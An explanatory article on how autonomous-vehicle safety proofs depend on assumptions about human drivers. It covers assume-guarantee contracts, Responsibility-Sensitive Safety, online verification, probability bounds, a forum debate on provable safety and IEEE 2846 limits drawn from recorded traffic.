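# Modelling human drivers and their intentions in the safety guarantees of autonomous vehicles

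## What a safety contract assumes about people

It is hard to prove that an autonomous vehicle is safe because most collisions involve a second party, whom the car's engineers can't control. Engineers commonly address this with a safety contract, which guarantees that the vehicle will not cause a collision as long as other road users behave within stated limits. People look at their phones, run lights and change their minds halfway through a turn, so this condition sometimes fails. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on how well engineers can model the people around the car.

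An autonomous vehicle is waiting in an intersection to turn left, in a country that drives on the right. The light is green with no arrow, so the turn is unprotected, and the vehicle has to cross the path of oncoming traffic. Another car is approaching from 75 metres away at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour. Engineers call the autonomous vehicle the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users. Its software repeats three steps many times a second. Perception uses camera, radar and laser readings to estimate the other car's position and speed. Prediction extends that estimate over the next few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre that stays clear of the predicted paths.

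Suppose the ego vehicle needs four seconds to clear the other car's lane. At a steady speed, the other car covers 60 metres in that time, and the turn is safe. If its driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it covers 68 metres, and the turn is still safe. At 2 metres per second squared, it covers 76 metres, and the cars collide. The ego vehicle does the same thing in all three cases, so whether the turn is safe depends on how hard the other driver accelerates when the light turns yellow.

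### The contract as a pair

A contract for this turn assumes (A) that the oncoming driver accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared, and guarantees (G) that the ego vehicle leaves the lane before the other car arrives. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) proposed such a pair (A, G) for self-driving cars in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They called it "ill-posed" to guarantee anything about one road user while assuming nothing about the others. That seems right, because a driver who is free to do anything can swerve into a parked car, and no software in the parked car could prevent the collision.

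Assume-guarantee contracts come from computer science. *Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) traces them to Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving that a program which starts from a permitted condition ends in a permitted one. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) was an early attempt to attach probabilities to such contracts. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) defines when a component satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G. If M is the set of behaviours the component can show, it satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every possible behaviour within the assumption is also within the guarantee. An equivalent version replaces G with "G or not A".

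The "or not A" causes a problem when the assumption fails. If the oncoming driver accelerates hard and the cars collide, A was false, so "G or not A" is true and the ego vehicle has satisfied its contract. Phan-Minh gives the example of a garage where robot valets park the cars under a contract that assumes they work at a certain speed. If one car gets a flat tyre and its valet falls behind, the assumption is false and, on a literal reading, all the other valets may stop working. He calls such contracts fragile, and also underpromising, since a guarantee that has to hold under the worst permitted behaviour will be weak.

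A proof that a vehicle satisfies its contract shows that the vehicle is safe only if people behave as the contract assumes, and it is hard to be definite about the cases where they don't. Phan-Minh and colleagues suggested two assumptions for the road: that other agents will not make a collision inevitable, and that they will often, but not always, follow traffic law. The assumption about traffic law is realistic, but "often" is too vague to give a probability. The assumption about collisions is definite, but a driver who speeds through a red light can break it. The guarantee in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from 2017, also depends on assumptions about how other people behave.

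### What the ego vehicle cannot measure

Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, reviewed 200 models of driver behaviour and described them in one mathematical framework. Each driver has a physical state x (position, heading, speed) and an internal state b (goals, habits, a mental picture of the surroundings). At each time step the driver makes an incomplete observation z of the scene, uses it to update b, and chooses a control action u according to a policy π(b). The car then moves to a new x according to vehicle dynamics, which engineers can often model accurately. The ego vehicle's sensors can estimate x, but nothing on the vehicle can measure b, which contains most of what the contract depends on.

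Intent is the manoeuvre or destination a person has in mind. An oncoming driver may have a turn signal on and still plan to go straight. The review classifies 107 models that estimate intent, most commonly by giving each possible manoeuvre a probability. These probabilities are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that manoeuvres given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time.

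Attentiveness is whether a person is watching the traffic closely enough to respond in time. It starts to matter when the turn goes wrong. If the ego vehicle has to stop halfway across for a pedestrian, the oncoming driver must brake, and a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds uses up 30 of the available metres. Brown and colleagues classify distractedness and fatigue as "traits", along with skill and driving style.

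Drivers may also be unwilling to follow the rules. A driver who is wide awake and intends to go straight can still run a red light. Few of the models in the review estimated whether drivers intend to comply with traffic signals. This is awkward for anyone writing a safety contract, because contracts often assume that people will obey the rules.

An engineer's uncertainty about what a driver will do can come from randomness or from ignorance. The same driver at the same yellow light sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't, and a probability describes this randomness. The engineer may also not know how often drivers in a particular town brake at yellow lights, which is ignorance that more data can reduce. Suppose drivers break the assumption in 1 of 100,000 encounters in a careful town and in 1 of 1,000 in a careless one, and nobody knows which town the car is going to. Averaging the two rates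 gives about 1 in 2,000, which is half the true rate in the careless town. A bound that has to hold in either town must use 1 in 1,000.

Schön, Haesaert and Soudjani (2025), in *Formal Control for Uncertain Systems via Contract-Based Probabilistic Surrogates*, separate randomness from ignorance in a model of two vehicles at an intersection. New random noise enters at every time step. The fraction of its speed that a vehicle carries over to the next step is fixed but unknown, between 0.79 and 0.81. To account for what the simplified model leaves out, such as the effect of the other car's heading on its forward progress, an imaginary adversary can choose any disturbance from a given set. The lower bound on the probability of success must hold for every value of the unknown fraction and every choice the adversary could make. The paper lists driver behaviour with friction and aerodynamic drag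 as possible sources of the uncertainty, which gives some idea of how coarsely such a model treats people.

Even a good model can become inaccurate through distribution shift, a difference between the behaviour in the data behind the model and the behaviour the vehicle meets in use. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) treats "no distribution shift" as a separate assumption that what the system observes in operation follows the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate its model. This assumption might fail if a model of weekday commuters is used in traffic from a Saturday football match. The vehicle could also cause the shift, if drivers learn that driverless cars always yield and start cutting in front of them.

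That paper surveys 104 others on the control, verification and runtime checking of software-controlled machines, and extracts 423 assumptions from them. More than half of the labels attached to these assumptions concern the mathematical model, and less than 6 per cent concern human behaviour. The survey left out research on human interaction, so explicit assumptions about people are probably somewhat more common in the wider literature, but they do seem to be rare in engineers' proofs.

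### From a conditional promise to a lower bound

Call one interaction between the ego vehicle and another road user an encounter, and let A also stand for the event that people keep to the assumption during it. Either A holds in an encounter or it doesn't, so

P(safe) = P(A) · P(safe | A) + P(not A) · P(safe | not A).

Nobody knows these conditional probabilities exactly. Suppose, though, that a proof or a test shows that P(safe | A) is at least p₁ and P(safe | not A) is at least p₂. Then

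P(safe) ≥ P(A) · p₁ + P(not A) · p₂.

If nothing is known about what happens when people break the assumption, p₂ must be set to zero, which leaves P(safe) ≥ P(A) · p₁. Underestimating P(A) also keeps the bound valid, provided p₁ is at least as large as p₂.

In *ScenicProver*, a software tool for verifying systems with learned components, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) proved a rule of this form, called weak merge. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which they split into perception, control and actuation. Perception takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. A proof covers these cases, and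 simulated tests cover the rest. This gave a stronger bound than testing the whole system as one block with the same computing budget.

The bound applies to the simulated system, and the paper leaves the gap between simulation and road to later work. The example is also easier than a left turn, because its conditions concern the weather and the width of a car, which a simulator can generate as needed. For a contract about people, P(A) has to be estimated from observations of their behaviour.

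Some invented numbers give a feel for the sizes involved. Say people break the assumption in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and when they keep to it the vehicle fails in 1 of 10 million. With p₂ at zero,

P(safe) ≥ 0.9999 × 0.9999999 ≈ 0.9998999.

The bound falls short of 1 by about 1.001 in 10,000, of which people account for 1 and the vehicle for 0.001. Making the vehicle a hundred times more reliable would barely change the bound. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the bound falls to 0.9998999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.90. Adding up the 1,000 failure probabilities, which is valid even if the encounters aren't independent, also gives a bound of about 0.90. The vehicle satisfies its contract, in the "G or not A" sense, with probability 0.9999999 per encounter, but it would be a bad mistake to quote that as a safety figure.

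Changing p₂ does move the bound. If the vehicle comes through safely in 99 of every 100 encounters in which somebody breaks the assumption, the shortfall drops to about 1.1 in a million, and the bound over 1,000 encounters rises to 0.999. Zero is a pessimistic value for p₂, since most people who break a traffic rule on a given day do not crash, but it is the only defensible value until there is evidence for a higher one.

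Engineers can also raise P(A) by assuming less. If the contract for the left turn allows the oncoming driver to accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared instead of 1, fewer drivers will break it, but the ego vehicle will need a gap of 84 metres instead of 68 and may wait a long time at a busy intersection. At the other extreme, *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves that no collisions happen if every vehicle follows a common protocol, in which cars signal their intentions without error and settle conflicts by comparing how often each has had to hold back. The probability of safety given A is then 1, but human drivers do not exchange these counts, so wherever people drive, P(A) is zero, and so is the first term of the bound.

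### Encounters, hours and miles

A probability per encounter means little until "encounter" is defined. Suppose the ego vehicle lets eight oncoming cars pass and turns in front of the ninth. An analyst could count that as one encounter or nine, and the failure rate per encounter would differ ninefold even though the risk is the same.

Converting a risk per encounter into a risk per mile or hour requires the rate at which encounters happen. In a city with 10 encounters per mile, the 1,000 encounters of the example amount to 100 miles, or five hours at 20 miles per hour. On a quiet road with one encounter per mile, they amount to 1,000 miles. The same per-encounter bound therefore allows ten times as much risk per mile in the city. Risk per hour also tends to look lower for a slow car because it covers less ground. Vin and colleagues state their braking requirement per case. The car must stay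 at least x metres from the one ahead in at least y per cent of cases, with confidence z. Whether a given y is good enough depends on how many cases occur in a day of driving.

The confidence z is needed because tests are finite. Suppose n independent encounters pass without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p as roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero, and gave it for n above 30.

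In the invented example, the rule of three requires 30,000 encounters without a single human violation to support the figure of 1 in 10,000. Supporting 1 in 10 million for the vehicle takes 30 million encounters in which people kept to the assumption and the vehicle never failed. Somebody will probably break the assumption during 30,000 encounters, and the analyst then needs a formula that allows for failures. Vin and colleagues use the standard one, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which reduces to the rule of three when there are no failures.

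The bound on safety needs a limit for the people and a limit for the vehicle, and combining them lowers the overall confidence. If two independent limits each hold with 95 per cent confidence, both hold together with a confidence of 0.95 × 0.95, about 90 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining rule-of-three limits also compounds their pessimism. The true rates are unlikely to sit at their upper limits at the same time, but a formal guarantee cannot rely on that.

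This arithmetic does not account for distribution shift. The rule of three holds only if the test encounters are representative of future ones, so 30,000 encounters without a violation in a quiet suburb do not bound how often drivers will violate the contract's assumptions downtown.

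## Proofs that hold if people follow the rules

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that engineers who assume every driver in dense traffic wants to hit the ego vehicle will predict a collision every few seconds. Engineers therefore assume that people follow rules, and how useful a proof is on a real road depends on which rules the engineers choose.

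Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the best-known rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted a proof because testing takes too long. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. They also found simulation inadequate, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not show how a rare, odd manoeuvre by the next version confuses the humans nearby.

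RSS guarantees only that the ego vehicle will never cause a collision, and its rules define "cause" precisely. They formalise the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when they could harm others. Informally, a driver shouldn't run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on the right of way or drive carelessly where the view is blocked, and should avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

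### The following distance

In the simplest case, the ego vehicle follows another car in a single lane. The lead car may brake at any moment, at up to B metres per second squared. During its response time ρ, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder until it stops.

If the ego vehicle starts at speed v, it covers vρ + ½aρ² during the response time and ends it at speed v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed u stops in u²/2b, so the ego vehicle needs another (v + aρ)²/2b. The lead car, starting at speed w, stops in w²/2B. The gap has to cover the difference:

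d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the ego vehicle might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and will brake at 4, and the lead car brakes at no more than 8. Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. That is about two seconds of driving, close to what many driving instructors teach. If the lead car can brake at 10, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the ego vehicle needs a gap of about 45.4 metres. If the lead car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected that assumption because traffic would not flow if every car allowed for it.

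The figure for the lead car's braking, B, is an assumption about a person and that person's brakes, and the ego vehicle can't measure it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that if the lead car brakes harder than B, the proof breaks and there might be an accident. Whether there is one depends on how hard the ego vehicle brakes. Suppose it keeps a gap of 40.4 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at the minimum of 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 6 metres per second, but if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², it stops about a metre short. Most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road, so the true value of p₂ in the lower bound could be quite high for this violation, but the proof doesn't provide a number for it.

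With a larger B, the assumption holds more often, but the car drives more timidly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, and the IEEE 2846 standard later addressed which assumptions are reasonable.

### Danger, response and blame

RSS has a similar formula for the distance cars must keep at their sides. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Each driver must then make the proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last.

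When one car closes in on another in the same lane, the lengthwise distance is the last to become unsafe. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least b after its response time, and the lead car may do anything except brake harder than B. When two cars travel side by side, they are already too close lengthwise and only the sideways distance keeps them safe, so a car that drifts toward the other must stop drifting. A driver who fails to make the proper response is to blame for any collision that follows.

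Even when the ego vehicle is blameless, it must brake or swerve if the neighbour keeps drifting, as long as it can do so without breaking its duty to a third car. It plans this escape with a crude forecast that the neighbour will keep its present acceleration until it stops. There is no guarantee that the forecast is right or that an escape exists.

At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another. A green light gives priority, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car already stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. Suppose the ego vehicle has a green light, and a car on the cross street is approaching a red light at 15 metres per second. The rules count the distance as safe while that car could still stop before the junction, which takes 39.75 metres with the same parameters as before. Until the car is that close, the rules treat a driver who is about to brake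 the same as one who is reading a text message. Half a second later, it becomes clear that the driver isn't braking, and the ego vehicle has a little over two seconds to get out of the way. A good estimate of the driver's attentiveness could give it more time, but the rules don't use one.

### What the proof establishes

The proof that the proper response works is by induction over time. The cars start at a safe distance. While the distance stays safe, they don't collide, because it must become unsafe before any collision. If it does become unsafe, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the ego vehicle has stopped, and the argument repeats. With many cars on the road, the ego vehicle works out the response required for each one separately and follows the strictest. This is possible because RSS never requires a driver to speed up for a car behind. Such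 a rule could require a car to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gave the clearest account of the logic. He writes each rule as a pair (C, P), where C is a condition on present positions and speeds that a computer can check immediately, and P is the proper response. For each rule, the theorem is that if C holds now, the ego vehicle carries out P, and other road users behave as assumed, then no collision occurs.

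Hasuo also requires, separately, that a rule be responsible. While the ego vehicle carries out P, it must itself respect the principles that it expects of others, so that they can rely on it in turn. This is the assume-guarantee pair again, with every road user both making the assumption and giving the guarantee. Hasuo's argument for responsibility is informal, because the principles are in ordinary language. He also notes that the following-distance theorem leaves out events such as a comet hitting the lead car and stopping it dead. The formula also doesn't cover more likely events, such as the lead car running into a fallen tree and stopping almost as suddenly.

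To extend the theorem from one rule to a whole journey, an engineer has to show that at every moment either some condition C holds or the car is carrying out a response P that it began while the matching C held. Hasuo sees two obstacles. Driving software contains learned components, whose behaviour is hard to prove anything about, and the list of rules would have to cover every one of a huge number of driving scenarios.

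Engineers can get around the first obstacle with the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives the car while a simple monitor checks C. When C is about to fail, the monitor switches control to a second, simpler controller that carries out P. Nobody then has to prove anything about the complex controller. But the rules still don't cover every situation, and in those they miss, the complex controller drives without a guarantee. So even when everyone follows the rules, p₁ is 1 only in the covered scenarios, and only if the sensors are accurate and the brakes work.

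The mathematics of the covered cases is largely sound. Hasuo worried about human error in pen-and-paper proofs, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses this for the lengthwise rules. It reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that there are no collisions, and a translation into Python code that preserves the proof.

Car makers could also modify the cars that humans drive. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye proposed a version of RSS for these cars, in which the car brakes by itself when its driver follows too closely. The guarantee again holds when all agents comply, but this braking makes compliance more likely.

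### Roads that do not match the formula

Physical conditions can undermine a safety guarantee even when drivers are attentive and obey the law. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the physics behind the following-distance formula and found that slopes, road surfaces and the condition of the vehicle can all cause problems. The hardest case is when conditions change during braking. If the ego vehicle is on ice and can brake only at 1 metre per second squared, while the lead car is on dry road and brakes at 8, the required gap in their example rises from 40 metres to about 206. A car that always kept that distance in case of ice would be useless in a city.

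They also extended the formula to cover collisions that happen partway through braking. The original proof requires the ego vehicle's promised braking to be weaker than the hardest braking it expects of the lead car. Otherwise the gap may be smallest while both cars are still moving. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while a heavy lorry ahead is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Ignoring response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But after 2.5 seconds, when both have slowed to 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle has gained 12.5 metres on the lorry, so it would already have hit the lorry. This case matters in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested a higher braking figure for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human.

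One answer to the objection about ice is that RSS allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and his co-authors, one of whom worked at Mobileye's parent company Intel, proposed going further and dividing driving conditions into many small domains, each with its own parameters. A proof can then hold within each domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised which domain it is in. This seems sensible, but the bound must then include the probability that the car gets the domain wrong, and a car may well detect black ice only when it brakes on it.

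### One protocol for every car

Cai and colleagues required far more of drivers than RSS does, and proved that no cars collide and that every car reaches its destination. Their cars move in steps on a grid of squares. Within each step they take turns, and a car moves before those behind it travelling in the same direction, so a follower already knows what the leader has done. Each car chooses an intended action using an assume-guarantee profile, a list of ten rules ranked by importance, and reveals its choice to the cars around it. The protocol settles any conflict over a lane change before any car moves.

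Every car also keeps a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. In the simulations, the top speed was three squares per step and braking reduced a car's speed by one each step, so a car at top speed could stop within three squares. The protocol forbids any action that causes a collision or leaves any car, including the one acting, without a safe backup plan.

The safety theorem rests on an invariant, a condition that stays true from each step to the next. The invariant is that every car has a safe backup plan at the start of the step. When this holds, every car has at least one permitted action. If every car takes one, no cars collide and every backup plan is still safe at the start of the next step. So if the cars begin in a safe arrangement, they stay safe for as long as they all follow the protocol.

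Cars could satisfy a safety guarantee by never moving, so Cai and colleagues also proved liveness, meaning that every car eventually reaches its destination. This proof holds only if the whole road network contains fewer than M − 1 cars, where M is the number of squares in the smallest loop of road, leaving out intersections. If that loop has 40 squares, the network can hold at most 38 cars. With more, cars could block each other in a ring, each waiting for the next to move.

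They ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps, with no collisions. The cars also avoided deadlock, even though traffic was denser than the liveness theorem allows. On average, however, only 77, 36 and 43 per cent of the cars on the three maps had arrived by the end. Every simulated car followed the protocol, so the runs check the theorem and the code but provide no evidence about how people drive.

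Every agent must follow the protocol and reveal its intentions, which rules out human drivers, and the protocol does not cover pedestrians or cyclists. RSS does not require agents to exchange messages. A human driver can satisfy its assumptions without knowing them, by not braking or swerving too hard, so P(A), the probability that the assumptions hold, can be well above zero.

### Checking every legal movement

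RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of scenario. Online verification avoids this by checking the car's plans as it drives. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic law. Several times a second, the software computes every position that each road user could legally reach over the next few seconds. It accepts a planned path only if it avoids all these positions and ends in a manoeuvre that brings the ego vehicle to safety, such as braking to a stop. If the next plan fails, the car carries out the safe ending of the last plan that passed.

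The prediction software in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) first calculates where a vehicle could physically go. By default, a vehicle can accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction, so after t seconds it must be within 4t² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. This is a disc with a radius of 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. The software then removes positions that the vehicle could reach only by breaking a rule, such as leaving the road, reversing, entering a lane for oncoming traffic, ignoring priority or going more than 20 per cent over the speed limit. If the engineers forget a rule, the set of positions is larger than it needs to be, but the proof still holds. The software also adds a hypothetical vehicle or pedestrian at each relevant edge of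 its field of view, in case one is hidden there.

Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour for the left turn with an oncoming car 75 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second. The default rules cap the other car's speed at 16.7 metres per second (60 kilometres per hour), so it can cover at most about 66 metres in the four seconds that the ego vehicle needs, and the turn passes the check. A driver who accelerates at 2 metres per second squared would still hit the ego vehicle, but would be doing 83 kilometres per hour by then, far above the assumed cap.

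When the software observes a driver breaking a rule, it relaxes its assumption about that driver. If it measures the oncoming car at 18 metres per second, it raises the car's assumed maximum speed to slightly above that, about 19.4. The car could then cover 77 metres in four seconds, so the ego vehicle has to wait. If a driver starts reversing, the software stops assuming that they won't.

This improves on a fixed assumption, but it works only for violations the car has already seen. A driver who is about to run a red light while looking at a phone has not yet broken any rule that the sensors can detect. If an oncoming driver starts to speed when the ego vehicle is halfway across the lane, the software can update its prediction, but it checked the escape manoeuvre against the old prediction. Koschi and Althoff propose that the car switch to reducing harm if a collision has become inevitable.

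Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction on public roads around Munich in March 2019, in four drives along a 17-kilometre route. The software made predictions for 163,715 detected road users over 29,818 planning steps, presumably counting the same person again at each step. It had to relax the speed-limit assumption for 0.21 per cent of the motor vehicles and the acceleration limit for 6.91 per cent of the pedestrians. For 31 per cent of the cyclists, it dropped the assumption that they stay on the road. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these violations to measurement error and gaps in the car's map, such as a missing cycle lane. The percentages therefore combine human behaviour with measurement and map errors, and are not estimates of P(A). The team computed the ego vehicle's paths after the drives, because the authorities had not yet approved driving them. The planner found a safe path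 in all but a few situations.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports 127 tests on a closed site in which the system drove a BMW among foam dummies and simulated traffic. In some tests, Pek deliberately used a bad planner that accelerated towards obstacles and weaved at random, and the safety layer braked or swerved in time. In one test, a simulated car cut in 45 metres ahead and braked hard, and the BMW steered onto the hard shoulder. The tests are good evidence that the safety layer can control a real car in both rain and sunshine, but they provide no evidence about how people behave because Pek simulated every moving road user.

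Because the check doesn't depend on where a plan comes from, engineers can use it with almost any planner. In *SanDRA* (2025), for example, a large language model proposes the driving decisions. The guarantee still covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules.

A car can also fall back on the person inside it, but the contract must then include that person. Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2014) showed in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* how to construct a controller that drives by itself when it can and otherwise warns the driver to take over. The contract assumes a response time, and the controller must warn the driver at least that long before things could go wrong. If the designers assume four seconds and a drowsy driver takes six, a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres further than the proof allowed for. The guarantee depends directly on the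 driver's attentiveness, though a camera in the cabin can at least monitor it.

### Causing a crash and having one

In September 2024, users of the internet forum LessWrong argued about these proofs after David Manheim (2024) posted an essay there, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, that used RSS to show that formal proof can be useful in the physical world. He proposed building the car in layers: a proven operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and simple proven code that stops the neural network from breaking the RSS rules.

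Manheim had written that if everybody follows the rules, such cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called this plainly false, because the road might be slippery or the software might misread the layout of the lanes. He accepted that the proofs were valid, but only in "an extremely simplified toy world", and he thought the whole question was how to get from that world to real streets. Manheim replied that he had meant "cause" accidents, not "have" them, and changed the word. He argued that a car that had to prevent all harm, whoever was at fault, would need the powers of a "universal dictator". He counted slippery roads among the problems that ordinary reliability engineering already handles.

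They also disagreed about pedestrians. Habryka thought that RSS in effect assumes pedestrians follow RSS too, and that a car could satisfy it while driving recklessly among people who don't. Manheim pointed to the rules for residential streets, where pedestrians have priority and the car must be able to stop outside a circle of 50 centimetres around anyone standing in the road. That figure assumes a person takes half a second to respond and speeds up and slows down at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Habryka has a point about crossings with signals, though. If the pedestrian light is red, the car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there and may pass at normal speed. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that the car isn't responsible.

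Manheim's corrected claim is that the car satisfies its contract in the "G or not A" sense, which may be what matters to a court or an insurer. Habryka asked the right question for a lower bound on safety. Another commenter doubted that blame is well defined outside the model. If a car skids on oil from an overturned lorry, or on ice that the city failed to salt, it is hard to say who caused the crash.

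Another commenter expected the layer of proven code either to restrict the car so much that it couldn't drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim thought the rules were mostly limits on speed and on when to change lanes, which are easy to check. The Munich drives partly support him, because a planner restricted to proven paths could nearly always find one in ordinary traffic.

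Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised the broadest objection. A car has to predict the behaviour of toddlers, deer and people on kinds of scooter that didn't exist when its engineers wrote the software. To be cautious around them, it has to detect when something is unfamiliar, and he believes no one can guarantee that it will. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed in general, but thought this didn't affect his narrower claim about causing accidents.

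Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating the assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. Manheim liked the idea and added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to his title. Assuming that lead cars brake at up to 10 metres per second squared instead of 8 is progress by that measure, but each car then needs 5 more metres of road. Dropping the assumption that pedestrians wait at a red light would disrupt traffic far more, because cars would have to slow down for everyone standing at a kerb.

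## Recorded traffic and how often people break the assumptions

A proof can show that the ego vehicle won't hit the car ahead if that car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, but finding out how often drivers brake harder requires recording traffic and counting. The count gives an estimate of P(A), the probability that people keep to the assumption, and helps engineers choose the limit.

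### What the standards ask for

IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, published the main standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It requires developers to consider, in their safety models, a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. In an overview from shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defined reasonably foreseeable behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

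Each assumption is a limit on motion. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the assumption limits how hard that car may brake. When a car drives alongside, the assumptions limit its sideways speed and acceleration and its driver's response time. At junctions, they limit braking, turning and response time, and the scenario allows for a driver who runs a red light. The limit on response time is probably the closest the standard comes to an assumption about attentiveness.

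The overview writes these limits as symbols without setting their values. It identifies only two such numbers in regulation as of early 2022. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the system above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't determine the values either. In the literature that the working group reviewed, top speeds for pedestrians ranged from 1.8 metres per second for a walker to 12.4 metres per second for a runner, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed, and a car that allowed for someone running that fast at every kerb would barely move.

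IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice, covers how to choose values that suit the scenario, update them as the scenario develops, and check them by comparing the safety model's output with a performance target (IEEE, 2025). An amendment, 2846a, adds lane changes and more types of road user. In May 2026 its approved draft was on sale, and the formal version was expected that summer (IEEE, 2026). The committee's voting members are eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, so some of the firms that write the assumptions also build cars that rely on them. IEEE's working group warns that following either document doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system, and the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction.

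### Limits taken from recordings

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The software treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, found the scenarios it was in, and stored the motion of everyone around it. The study set the limit for each quantity at the largest value in the data. For the braking of a car ahead, the largest value in 328 cases was 2.01 metres per second squared.

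That number would be dangerous in the following-distance formula. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with the parameters used earlier: a response time of half a second, possible acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and guaranteed braking of 4. A lead car that brakes at no more than 2.01 then takes longer to stop than the ego vehicle does, so a gap of about 1.5 metres would count as safe. Drivers on a campus with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour had little reason to brake hard.

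A recorded maximum also has no percentile attached, but the number of cases behind it gives an upper limit on how often new drivers should exceed it. If 328 independent cases all stay at or below some value, the rule of three puts the share of future cases above that value at no more than about 3/328, or 1 in 109, with 95 per cent confidence. Certad and colleagues had three cases of pedestrians walking ahead of a car, and warned that the resulting limit might not be representative. Maxima are also sensitive to tracking errors. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road was recorded at 8.24 metres per second, and could have been a student sprinting or a cyclist with the wrong label.

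De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), of the Dutch research institute TNO, attached a probability to the limit in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They used 63 hours of driving data to look for limits that a car would stay within for an hour with 99 per cent probability. The limit for a braking car ahead was 5.47 metres per second squared. The closest foreseeable distance for a car cutting in was 0.81 metres. In the same formula, a braking limit of 5.47 gives a following distance of 28.8 metres, compared with 40.4 metres for a limit of 8.

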